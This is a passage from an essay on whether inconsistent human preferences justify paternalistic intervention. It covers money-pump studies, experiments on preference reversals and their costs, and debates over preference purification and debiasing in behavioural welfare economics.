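In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) estimated how much money a dealer could extract from real shoppers. They used checkout records from 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993, and grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods. They assumed a household preferred what it bought to anything else it could have afforded at the time, and looked for purchases that implied contradictory preferences.

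Suppose a household buys three tins of coffee and one box of cereal when coffee costs $4 and cereal costs $2. Later the prices are reversed, and it buys one tin of coffee and three boxes of cereal. It spends $14 each time, but each time it could have bought the other basket for $10. It therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other. A dealer who knew this could buy each basket when it cost $10 and sell it to the household when it cost $14. He would make $8, or about 29 percent of the $28 the household spent.

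Echenique and colleagues found at least one contradiction in the purchases of 396 households. On average, a dealer could have taken about 6 percent of what a household spent in the periods involved, or $12.80 out of an average monthly food budget of $213. This overstates what he could have taken over the two years, because contradictions were rare. The economists could compare 325 pairs of periods for each household, and the median household had two pairs that conflicted.

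The households may not have been inconsistent. The records gave the shelf price of each product, but some customers had used coupons. When the economists allowed for errors of the size that coupons would cause, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. They acknowledge that their test is biased towards this result. But the test did not reject consistency in even 5 percent of the cases until they reduced the assumed errors to a fifth of that size.

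They also simulated shoppers who spent the same budgets at random, and on average only three or four out of 494 contradicted themselves. Real shoppers contradicted themselves far more often, even though they presumably gave some thought to what they bought. An intervener who used this test to decide whom to help would pass over almost everyone who shopped at random.

Echenique and colleagues call their dealer a fictional character. A real dealer would have to predict both purchases and compete with other dealers. If a rival offers the same trades for a smaller fee, the loss shrinks, which is part of the economist Robert Sugden's case for markets. The opportunities are also hard to find. Twenty-six periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles of purchases, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four periods. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in *The Money Pump as a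 Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that the average loss is impractical to compute for large datasets. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) returns to the problem with the same shoppers.

It is also unclear how much one can infer about a person's welfare from the extractable sum. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends it as a measure of how far a consumer departs from maximizing a stable utility function. But an intervener needs to know how much worse the departure makes the consumer's life.

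### People who were actually pumped

Some experimenters have taken the dealer's role with people who reverse their preferences between two bets. In a classic pair, the first bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The second has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

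*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) explains how a dealer can exploit someone who prefers one option but puts a higher dollar value on another. Suppose a woman with $2 prefers the safer of two tickets but values it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. The dealer sells her the riskier ticket for $5. She pays her $2 and owes him $3. He lets her swap it for the safer ticket, then buys that one back for $3, which cancels her debt. She has no ticket and has lost her $2.

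Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through trades that exploited their preference reversals. By Arkes and colleagues' account, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two of these trades, and from 55 to 1 after three in a group with no limit on the number of trades. Cherry and Shogren found in 2007 that only 2 of their 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds. In an earlier experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, however, exploitation reduced the average cost of a reversal by 39 percent, but people reversed their preferences as often as before.

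In most of these experiments, people corrected themselves after a few small losses. An intervener who had blocked the trades would have saved them a few dollars and might have kept them from learning. But they could learn because the losses came quickly and the same kind of choice came up again, whereas someone choosing a pension may not discover her mistake for thirty years.

An agent can also lose one inconsistency and acquire another. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer let people trade similar bets in a market where nobody exploited them. The usual reversal disappeared, but more people chose the riskier bet while putting a higher price on the safer one.

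Arkes and colleagues looked for further evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on intransitive preferences and money pumps, but none showed a person being continually exploited because their preferences ran in a circle among three or more options. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related violations, only four tested whether the violations cost anyone money. They then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that treated two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. An older experiment had found the same mistake with real money.

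Arkes and colleagues point out that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. Many researchers seem to have thought the costs too obvious to need testing, and others may not have published null results. But someone who wants to interfere with another person to prevent a loss should have some evidence that the loss is likely, and Arkes and colleagues found none for circular preferences.

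### Are consistent people better off?

Incoherence might also make people poorer without any dealer, through years of slightly bad decisions. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested whether consistent people are wealthier. They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 choices each, dividing a budget every time between two accounts that were equally likely to be the one that paid out. The price of a point differed between the accounts and changed each round. The economists then calculated how much they would have to shrink each participant's budgets to remove every contradiction from her choices, which was about 12 percent on average.

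Choi and colleagues compared these results with the wealth of 517 households in which the participant handled the finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, those whose participant was one standard deviation more consistent had about 18 percent more wealth. The estimate hardly changed when they also accounted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan.

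This is the best evidence for the intervener, but the researchers did not make anyone more consistent, so they could not test whether greater consistency makes people richer. They interpret consistency as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. In line with this, participants who got one more answer right on a three-question reasoning test had about 12 percent more wealth. If that ability explains both the consistency and the wealth, an intervener who makes someone's preferences consistent has not given her the ability that leads to wealth.

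Even within the experiment, perfect consistency did not guarantee good choices. A participant who always put her whole budget into the first account would be perfectly consistent. But whenever points in the second account were cheaper, she could have bought more of them with the same chance of being paid. Twenty-nine participants almost always chose as she did.

Other evidence does not show that consistency helps. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, to estimate how common prostate cancer is, how reliable the PSA blood test for it is, and how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. Arkes and colleagues report zero correlation between the consistency of these estimates and their accuracy. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Berg and colleagues also found no sign that inconsistent beliefs led to economic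 loss. However, the men's beliefs about the benefits and harms of the test did not explain whether they had taken it, so inconsistent beliefs could do little damage.

In another experiment that Arkes and colleagues describe, Berg, Eckel and Johnson asked more than 800 people to make 72 decisions. Those who were inconsistent over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average than those who did not, even after the researchers adjusted for income, schooling and attitudes to risk. Like the Dutch study's finding, this is only a correlation. The two studies give an intervener little basis for predicting whether making a particular person consistent would benefit them.

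### Removing one of two faults

A repair can also do harm, because one fault sometimes compensates for another. Suppose a homeowner has a 0.10 chance of a burst pipe that would cost her $1,000, so insurance against it is worth $100 on average. She thinks the chance is only 0.05, but she counts losses double, so the risk feels to her like a cost of 0.05 × $1,000 × 2 = $100. She doesn't double the premium, because she regards it as an ordinary price. She is therefore willing to pay exactly what the insurance is worth.

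Counting losses double makes her inconsistent, because the same $1,000 matters twice as much to her when it is described as a loss as when it is described as a missed gain. If an intervener persuades her to stop doubling losses but doesn't change her estimate of the risk, she will now pay at most $50, so she will turn down a policy that costs $80.

| | Chance she gives the burst pipe | Most she will pay | Policy at $80 | Policy at $150 |
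|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.05 | $100 | Buys | Refuses |
| Doubling removed | 0.05 | $50 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Chance corrected | 0.10 | $200 | Buys | Buys |
| Both | 0.10 | $100 | Buys | Refuses |

She gives up $20 on average by refusing the $80 policy, and she bears the risk of a large bill. She is also now coherent, because her credences of 0.05 in a burst pipe and 0.95 in no burst pipe add up to 1, and she no longer values the same money in two ways. An intervener who checked only for inconsistency would think he had finished, because he can discover her remaining mistake only by learning about the pipes.

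Correcting her estimate without removing the doubling would lead her to pay $150 for a policy worth $100 on average. Whether that is a mistake depends on why she doubles. If losing $1,000 would hurt her twice as much as gaining it would please her, the policy may be worth $150 to her.

The example does not prove that she should keep doubling. The habit would also lead her to refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, which is worth $25 on average. If she often gets offers like that and seldom buys insurance, she may be better off without the habit. To work this out, an intervener would need to know which decisions she is likely to face and what other mistakes she makes.

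Economists know the general problem from Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). When the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

### Getting closer to coherence

Nobody can make a human being fully coherent. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Checking every pair of these 3,000 beliefs for consistency would require 4,498,500 comparisons. At one second each, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years of working days that their paper gives. Checking pairs would still miss some inconsistencies, since three beliefs can conflict when no two of them do.

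The philosopher Julia Staffel asks in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) why people who cannot be coherent should try to come close. In work with Glauber De Bona, she measures how incoherent a set of credences is by its distance from the nearest coherent set. They show that moving a person's credences straight towards that coherent set, even part of the way, makes them more accurate however things turn out. On suitable measures, it also makes the person less vulnerable to Dutch books.

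The gambler who has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in a dry day can illustrate this. One common way to score accuracy is to square the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what does not) and add up the squares. Lower scores are better.

| Credence in rain | Credence in a dry day | Sure loss on two $1 tickets | Score if it rains | Score if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
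| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 cents | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | None | 0.32 | 0.72 |

If she lowers both credences to 0.55, she halves her sure loss and improves her score whatever the weather. If she instead changes them to 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather, she also halves the sure loss, but her score becomes much worse if the day is dry. If she keeps 0.6 for rain and lowers the other credence to 0.4, she becomes fully coherent but is less accurate on a dry day than she was before. So the guarantee covers a particular way of becoming more coherent, in which she lowers both credences by the same amount.

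The guaranteed improvement is also small. Suppose the actual chance of rain is 0.3. The repair lowers her expected score from 0.52 to 0.50. If someone instead told her the forecast and she changed her credences to 0.3 and 0.7, her expected score would fall to 0.42. An intervener who knows the forecast can therefore help her more by sharing it than by making her coherent.

De Bona and Staffel's result is about the accuracy of credences and does not extend to how well a person's life goes. The homeowner's credences were perfectly coherent throughout, but her estimate of the risk stayed wrong, so she became worse off when someone made her preferences more coherent.

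### Professor Procrastinate

A choice that would be best for an ideal agent can be a bad one for someone who will not follow it through. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter give an example in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing prevents him. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declines, someone else will write a decent review.

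An ideal professor would accept. Jackson and Pargetter think Procrastinate should decline because of what he would actually do if he accepted. They still hold that he ought to accept and write, taken as a single course of action, but they don't think it follows that he ought to accept.

Other philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, object that this lets him off too easily. They argue that he should accept and write the review because he is able to, and that his laziness is no excuse for failing to do either. This may be the right standard for blaming him. But an editor who needs a review and knows his habits would be unwise to count on him just because he is able to write it.

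Procrastinate is not obviously incoherent. He might now prefer to write the review next month but prefer to put it off when the time comes, so that his preferences conflict over time. Or he might never stop wanting to write it but lack the willpower. In both cases, an intervener has to predict his later behaviour, just as the diner in the money pumps with foresight had to predict her own later choices.

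Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by someone else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. Accepting the invitation is better than declining it only if the chance that he will write the review is above 0.6. Jackson and Pargetter stipulate that he won't, but a real colleague would have to estimate the chance. If she accepts in his name because an ideal professor would, and then leaves him to write the review, she will probably bring about the worst outcome, which is no review.

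## Which consistent preferences should replace the inconsistent ones?

An intervener who expects a repair to help still has to decide which preferences should replace the old ones, and he can seldom work this out from the inconsistency itself. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment on coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and said at which of the same sums they would sell it back. Everyone could leave with either a mug or the money, so the two groups faced the same options. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

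Each student answered only one of the questions, but the experimenters assigned students to the groups at random, so many would presumably have named a different value in the other group. The usual explanation is that losing a mug matters more to people than gaining one. Already owning the mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much. But as Infante and colleagues point out, this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Someone who wanted to make a student consistent could choose either figure, or $5.

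### Savage changes his mind

In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, in the late afternoon than just after lunch, presumably because they were hungrier. The time of day when someone chooses is no reason to want different food next week. Many observers would say the healthier snack is the better choice, but they would be relying on their views about health, since the inconsistency alone doesn't favour either snack.

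An agent can also make the Allais choices consistent by playing safe both times or by taking the risk both times, and expected utility theory allows either. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, made the inconsistent choices himself when he first saw the problem. In his version, the first choice was between a certain $500,000 and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000 in the first and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

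Savage then rewrote the gambles as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets and saw that in both choices only eleven tickets made a difference. He asked himself whether he would rather have $500,000 outright or ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and described this as correcting an error.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what Savage did, but they doubt that his answer was the only correct one. He had added a third choice to the first two and trusted his inclination in that one most. Someone else might feel surest about the second choice and reverse the first. Savage was also revising his own preferences in light of a theory he accepted, whereas an intervener would be revising another person's.

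### The nearest consistent ranking

An intervener could try to change the person's preferences as little as possible. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the blogger niplav proposes a way to do this. Each option is a dot, with an arrow to every option the person likes less. If her preferences form a complete and transitive ranking, the dots can be placed in a line, with an arrow from each dot to every dot after it. If they don't, the intervener replaces them with the ranking that can be reached by adding or erasing the fewest arrows.

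The car buyer prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. There are six ways to rank three cars.

| Ranking, best first | Preferences it reverses |
|---|---|
| C, B, A | A over C |
| B, A, C | C over B |
| A, C, B | B over A |
| A, B, C | B over A, C over B |
| B, C, A | C over B, A over C |
| C, A, B | A over C, B over A |

Three of the rankings reverse only one of her preferences, so they are equally close to her actual preferences. The method rules out the other three, but this doesn't help her brother decide which car to sign for, because each remaining ranking puts a different car first.

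Ties like this are common, as niplav acknowledges. If someone has no preferences at all, every ranking is equally near. In niplav's tests on random sets of preferences, the average number of equally near rankings rose with the number of options. The method is also slow, because the program checks every possible ranking, and seven options have 5,040.

The method also treats gaps in a person's preferences as faults. Completing the donor's ranking would require an arrow between the reading charity and the longevity charity, but an arrow in either direction counts as one change, so the method gives no reason to choose one over the other. Yet the donor was not losing anything through the gap as long as she followed the Caprice Rule.

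An intervener could make the car buyer's circular preferences consistent by reversing the weakest one. Suppose she would pay up to $500 to have B instead of A, $800 to have C instead of B, and $200 to have A instead of C. Reversing her preference for A over C then seems the smallest change, and she ends up with C. But he can't learn these sums from the circle alone, so he has to ask her or watch what she pays. The mug experiment shows how much her answer can depend on how he asks.

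### Counting choices and setting them aside

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), take into account how often a person makes each choice. For each possible ranking of the options, their swaps index counts how many available options rank above the one she took each time she chooses, then adds up these counts. The ranking with the lowest total replaces her inconsistent preferences, and that total measures how inconsistent she is.

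Suppose the diner has chosen pineapple over mushroom six times, onion over pineapple three times and mushroom over onion once. Ranking onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third conflicts with only one of her choices. Ranking them pineapple, mushroom, onion conflicts with three, and ranking them mushroom, onion, pineapple conflicts with six. So the index selects the first ranking, and an intervener who followed the index would give her onion.

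This makes sense if she prefers onion to mushroom and picked mushroom once by accident. But the diner in the money pump prefers mushroom to onion every time. She picked mushroom over onion only once because the waiter offered her that choice only once. If he had offered it six times and the choice between pineapple and mushroom once, the index would have selected a different ranking, although her preferences were the same. The index can correct occasional slips, but when preferences are circular and stable, its result depends on which choices other people happened to offer.

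Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel leave some options unranked. They count one option as better for a person than another only if her choice between them doesn't change with conditions that seem irrelevant, such as whether she already owns the mug. Suppose a single student would value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. In both cases she would take the mug over $3, and $8 over the mug, so their approach keeps these preferences. At $5 she would keep a mug she owned but would not choose one over the money, so neither option counts as better.

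The rule protects every preference that she acts on consistently, but it gives no guidance about the clashing ones, which the intervener wanted to repair. Infante and colleagues call it rather unhelpful. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest ignoring choices that a person made when she was unable to pay attention, process information or do what she intended. That would identify which choice to ignore if the student had misread the list of prices, but students can understand both versions of the mug question and still give different answers.

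Another option is to drop whichever preference fits worst with everything else the person wants. Suppose the car buyer has always bought plain furniture and hard-wearing clothes, and has never cared how anything looked except car A. Her preference for A over C then fits worst, and without it she would choose C. This gives her brother a single answer based on her own attitudes.

However, the rule favours old preferences over new ones. A woman who grew up in a strict religious community may begin to want to leave it. That desire clashes with hundreds of settled preferences about her friends, marriage, food and holidays, so an intervener following the rule would remove it. Yet the desire may clash with the others only because it is recent.

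### Purified preferences

Many behavioural economists attribute some of an inconsistent person's choices to errors in reasoning, and try to reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on without those errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on the idea in *Nudge* (2008), where they recommend arranging options to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They regard a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

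In some cases purification is straightforward. Energy companies in some countries sell the same product at different tariffs, and consumers often fail to choose the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity, so an observer can tell which choice was the mistake. Infante and colleagues accept this example, but point out that the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of what the consumer thinks of them, and that no similar ranking exists for a mug and $5, or an apple and a Mars bar.

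"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" tests purification with the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. The manager wants to arrange the counter to suit the preference Joe would have if he reasoned perfectly. She therefore has to imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to everything anyone has published. If SuperReasoner took the same dish wherever it stood, the manager would know which one to put at the front.

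A version of Joe who reasoned without error might have no considered preference between the fruit and the cake. He would know how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. He would still feel Joe's inclination to take the dish at the front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of reasoning that he would break by following it. His choice could therefore depend on the display, and the manager would have learned nothing about what Joe really prefers.

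Hausman, who defends purification, does not think sound reasoning always produces complete preferences, though someone might object that a perfectly rational person must have them. If SuperReasoner had to rank the dishes, he might do so arbitrarily, and Joe would then have no reason to regard the ranking as his own preference. The threat of a money pump doesn't supply the missing preference either. Infante and colleagues note that a person who never exchanges anything can't be money-pumped, even though what she ends up with depends entirely on what she happened to start with.

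According to an essay on an LSE blog, the facts may not settle such choices because desires for health or tasty food are vague, and there may be several acceptable ways to trade them off. If so, someone who eats cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday may have made no mistake on either day. An observer would need specific evidence to show that she did, for example that she had a false belief about the cake.

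### An agent inside the agent

Infante and colleagues think that purification depends on an implausible picture of the mind. In this picture, each person contains a perfectly rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell. Poor attention, weak memory and lack of self-control belong to the shell, and they distort how the inner agent's preferences affect the person's behaviour. Purifying the person's preferences means working out what the inner agent wants despite these distortions.

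Infante and colleagues object that no psychological theory explains how the inner agent would arrive at its preferences. Kahneman argued in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that System 2 could act as the inner agent and produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself. Reflection probably evolved later than the automatic processes and may serve mainly to help them when they run into difficulty.

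Hausman replied in 2016 that nobody has an inner rational agent but that purification doesn't need one. He describes a woman who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges, which she regrets immediately afterwards. It is common knowledge that such binges are unhealthy. Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, and that people can see this without knowing anything about her mental processes. Infante and colleagues answered that his example makes sense only if one assumes an inner agent, and they offered counterexamples.

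Hausman's example is persuasive mainly because it contains more than an inconsistency. The woman's general concern for her health, her regret about her binges, and a relevant fact about sugar all suggest that she would choose fruit if she were rational. If she also regretted every slice of cake she had turned down at a party, her rational choice would be much less clear. The student with the mug has no similar regret to help an economist choose between $3.12 and $7.12.

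### Purification without an inner agent

The dispute depends partly on what "rational" means. If a preference is rational only when it results from correct reasoning, a person's purified preferences seem to require something in her that reasons correctly. But structural rationality, or coherence, doesn't depend on how she acquired her attitudes. She might become coherent because a friend pointed out a clash between them and suggested how to resolve it.

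A defender of purification can use this to do without the inner agent, by defining a person's purified preferences as those she would have if she were coherent but otherwise as similar as possible to the way she is now. Those preferences would not have to exist anywhere in her mind, just as the corrected version of a sentence does not have to be hidden inside the original for a proofreader to work it out.

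If she doesn't have these preferences, it is less obvious why satisfying them would be good for her. One answer draws on Hausman and Michael McPherson, who deny that a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers. They think her preferences are still good evidence of what benefits her when they concern her own welfare, take account of the relevant facts and contain no rational flaws. If a coherent version of the woman who binges would prefer fruit, that may be evidence that fruit is good for her as she is.

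The definition still doesn't guarantee a single answer. Suppose the woman intends to stay healthy, believes she must choose fruit to do so, and intends to eat cake. She could become coherent by choosing fruit instead or by giving up her intention to stay healthy. Each option takes one change, so she has two nearest repairs, just as the car buyer had three.

When several consistent sets of preferences are equally close to a person's own attitudes, the defender can choose among them by appealing to something almost everyone accepts, such as that health is usually good for people. He would use this claim only to break such ties, so he need not think that health always overrides what a person wants. If she coherently preferred a diet with a lot of cake, that would be strong evidence that the diet was good for her.

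This gives a sensible result about cake, but the tie-breaker comes from outside the woman's preferences. For the Jehovah's Witness who is torn between obeying God and seeing his daughter graduate, the usual tie-breaker would be that staying alive is good for people. That would favour the transfusion, but he is divided over whether staying alive matters more than obeying God. An intervener who relied on it could no longer claim to judge the patient only by the patient's own values. And no widely accepted truth about welfare establishes what a mug is worth to a student.

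### Can what is good for someone depend on the context?

In *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022) try to trace the difficulty to four assumptions that economists use to connect a person's choices with her welfare. Here is what each assumption implies for a student who could have either a mug or $5.

| Assumption | What it implies for the student |
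|---|---|
| Normative individualism | The mug can be better for her only if she would take it over $5 in some context, and it must be better if she would take it in every context |
| Behavioural context-independence | She makes the same choice whether or not she already owns the mug |
| Normative context-independence | The same option is better for her whether or not she already owns the mug |
| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, whatever she chooses is better for her |

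If a person makes the same choice in every context, consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence are consistent, and economists can infer her welfare from her choices. But suppose a student values a mug at $7.12 when selling and $3.12 when choosing. Offered $5, she would keep the mug if she owned it and take the money if she did not. Consumer sovereignty then implies that the mug is better for her in the first case and the money in the second. Normative context-independence implies that the same option is better for her in both cases, so an economist has to give up one of the two assumptions.

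Purification involves looking for one set of preferences behind all of a person's choices, so it keeps the assumption of normative context-independence. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think this assumption has limited support once the person's behaviour varies with context. Normative individualism doesn't help either, since the student would choose each option in some context. They conclude that there might be no general way to infer a person's true preferences from incoherent choices. They call this an impossibility result in their subtitle, but their conclusion is cautious and depends on how much support the assumption has.

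In a later paper, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that economists should say openly which values they are relying on. They consider normative individualism the most important one to keep and warn that an economist may violate it by deciding in advance what is good for people. Suppose an expert declared that a mug is worth $10 to everybody. He would have to say that the student was mistaken to take $8 instead, even though she would choose the $8 whether or not she owned the mug. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose consumer autonomy, a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that leaves room for people to make errors. They also want economists to say more about what counts as an error.

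### Correcting a refused bet

Purification might seem more promising for risky choices, because psychologists have a detailed theory of how people depart from expected utility theory. According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and they give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also overweight some probabilities and underweight others, compared with expected utility theory. An economist can estimate how strongly each tendency affects a person's choices and then calculate what that person would choose without them.

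Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed this method in 2001. They had in mind a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor uses prospect theory to estimate how much the patient values each state of health. She then removes the extra weight on losses and the distortion of probabilities, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility. The philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses this procedure in *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023) and calls it debiasing.

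Suppose a woman can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 if it lands heads and losing $60 if it lands tails. She values each dollar equally but counts losses double. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2 × 60 = −10 to her, so she refuses it. An economist who removes the doubling values the bet at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. He concludes that she should accept, and he may want to accept on her behalf.

Infante and colleagues ask what error such a correction is supposed to remove. Prospect theory explains the Allais choices by saying that the difference between a 99 percent chance and certainty matters more to people than the difference between 10 and 11 percent. Debiasing treats these choices as though people had got the probabilities wrong. But the experimenters tell them the probabilities, and someone who has just read that a chance is 1 percent will say so if asked. The Allais choices therefore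 don't show that people have false beliefs about the odds, even though they behave as if they did.

### What does she care about?

Thoma grants for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is the right theory of rational choice and that prospect theory describes people accurately. Her first objection is that even then, an economist can't be confident that the numbers he extracts measure a person's ends.

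The woman might care about features of a bet other than the money she could end up with. She might dread the wait for the coin to land, or value having no chance of a loss. Thoma imagines two people who make the same choices. One cares only about money, while the other also cares, for its own sake, about the probability of not losing any. Prospect theory assigns them the same numbers. An economist who corrects both in the same way ignores something the second person wants.

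The doubling raises the same difficulty. Losing $60 may really matter to the woman twice as much as gaining $60, or the word "lose" may make her give the money more weight than she thinks it deserves. Whether the homeowner should pay $150 for her insurance depended on a similar question. An economist would need to know more about the woman's mind than he can learn from her choices to tell which explanation is right. Thoma points out that this is hardest when economists make policy for many people they can't interview.

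In a few studies, however, the values that researchers obtained with prospect theory matched what people said about the strength of their preferences when no risk was involved. But Thoma notes that these studies covered only a limited range of gambles. One used only gambles with two possible gains, so it could not show whether the extra weight on losses is a bias.

### More than one rational way to take risks

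Thoma's second objection would apply even if the economist had measured the woman's ends perfectly. She illustrates it with Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, however many he has already eaten. He can have 47 cookies for certain or take an even chance of 100 cookies or none. The gamble gives him 50 cookies on average, but he prefers the 47. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, values cookies in the same way but prefers the gamble. Thoma thinks neither is irrational. They want the same thing, but Cookie Monster is more cautious in pursuing it.

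Expected utility theory allows for both the Cookie Monster and Cookie Aficionado. It represents the Cookie Monster's caution by giving each additional cookie less utility than the one before, even though he values them all equally. A person's utilities may therefore reflect her attitude to risk as well as how much she values each outcome. Debiasing treats the values it extracts as utilities and maximizes their average, so it makes everyone choose as Cookie Aficionado would.

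The woman may also be cautious about risk, and expected utility theory doesn't require her to accept the bet. If losing $60 has a utility of 0 for her and winning $100 has a utility of 1, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5. If keeping the money she has now has a utility of 0.55, she should refuse.

Her refusal is inconsistent only when combined with certain other choices. Suppose someone takes $60 from her and, once she is used to having less, offers her a choice between the $60 back and an even chance of $160 or nothing. She could end up with the same amounts as in the original bet. But now none of the outcomes feels like a loss, so she values the gamble at $80 and prefers it to the $60. Expected utility theory requires her to make the same choice in both cases.

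| | Win $100 or lose $60, or don't bet | Even chance of $160 or nothing, or $60 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Her own choices | Refuses the gamble | Takes the gamble |
| After debiasing | Takes the gamble | Takes the gamble |
| A cautious repair | Refuses the gamble | Refuses the gamble |

Either repair would make these two choices consistent by changing one of them. Debiasing uses the first repair because it treats the entire effect of the doubling as a mistake. Thoma sees no reason to assume that the woman was trying and failing to ignore risk. Some of her caution might well remain if she corrected herself.

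Thoma prefers a less interventionist method, in which the economist looks for the version of expected utility theory that most closely fits the person's actual choices. Suppose the woman has refused twelve bets like the first and accepted one like the second. Debiasing would reverse her twelve refusals, while the closest fit would reverse only her one acceptance.

Thoma's method respects her choices more, but it has the same weaknesses as other attempts to change as little as possible. If she had made only the two choices in the table, both repairs would be equally close to her choices. If she had been offered the second kind of bet twelve times and the first kind once, the closest consistent preferences would have her take every gamble. The method limits how far an economist may depart from a person's choices, but he can't use it to find out how she would resolve the conflict herself.

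### What is left of means paternalism

Thoma argues that means paternalists need a reliable way to find out what a person's ends are, and confidence that they can judge the best means to those ends better than she can. Debiasing appeared to meet both conditions, since it measures how much she values each outcome and then applies the correct theory of choice.

If Thoma's objections are right, making the woman take the bet may override one of her ends or fail to serve her ends any better. If she dislikes losses for their own sake, anyone who makes her take the bet overrides that end, even if he believes he is only correcting a bias. If she cares only about money but is cautious in pursuing it, he leaves her ends alone but replaces one reasonable way of pursuing them with another that is no better. Thoma compares this to making a traveller take the road on the right when the road on the left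 leads to the same place equally well.

Many of the other inconsistencies are conflicts between ends. Nobody can make the car buyer's circular preferences consistent without deciding how much speed, safety and beauty should each count. Thoma holds that resolving an incoherence in someone's ends without deferring to her is ends paternalism. An intervener who says he only tidied up the buyer's preferences is therefore understating what he did.

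Means paternalists have a stronger case when a person's ends are clear and a fact shows that she has chosen badly, as with the consumer on the expensive tariff. But then the intervener relies on that fact, as he would with Lois and her fish, and he would have the same reason to act if the person were perfectly coherent.

The doctor with the unconscious patient is in a different position, because she has to choose a treatment whether or not the survey answers agree. Infante and colleagues accept that she may adjust the answers to fit a theory she can use. Economists do something similar when their model of unemployment assumes that everyone has one home. They assign a person with two homes to one address, without claiming to have discovered where he really lives. Likewise, the doctor should not claim to have discovered the preferences she has constructed.

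If the patient is awake, the doctor can ask how they would like to become consistent. Bleichrodt and his colleagues recommend interviews in which patients reconsider their inconsistent answers, and they offer the correction for inconsistencies that remain. Thoma points out that asking people this arguably removes the need for paternalism.

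## What does respect for autonomy rule out?

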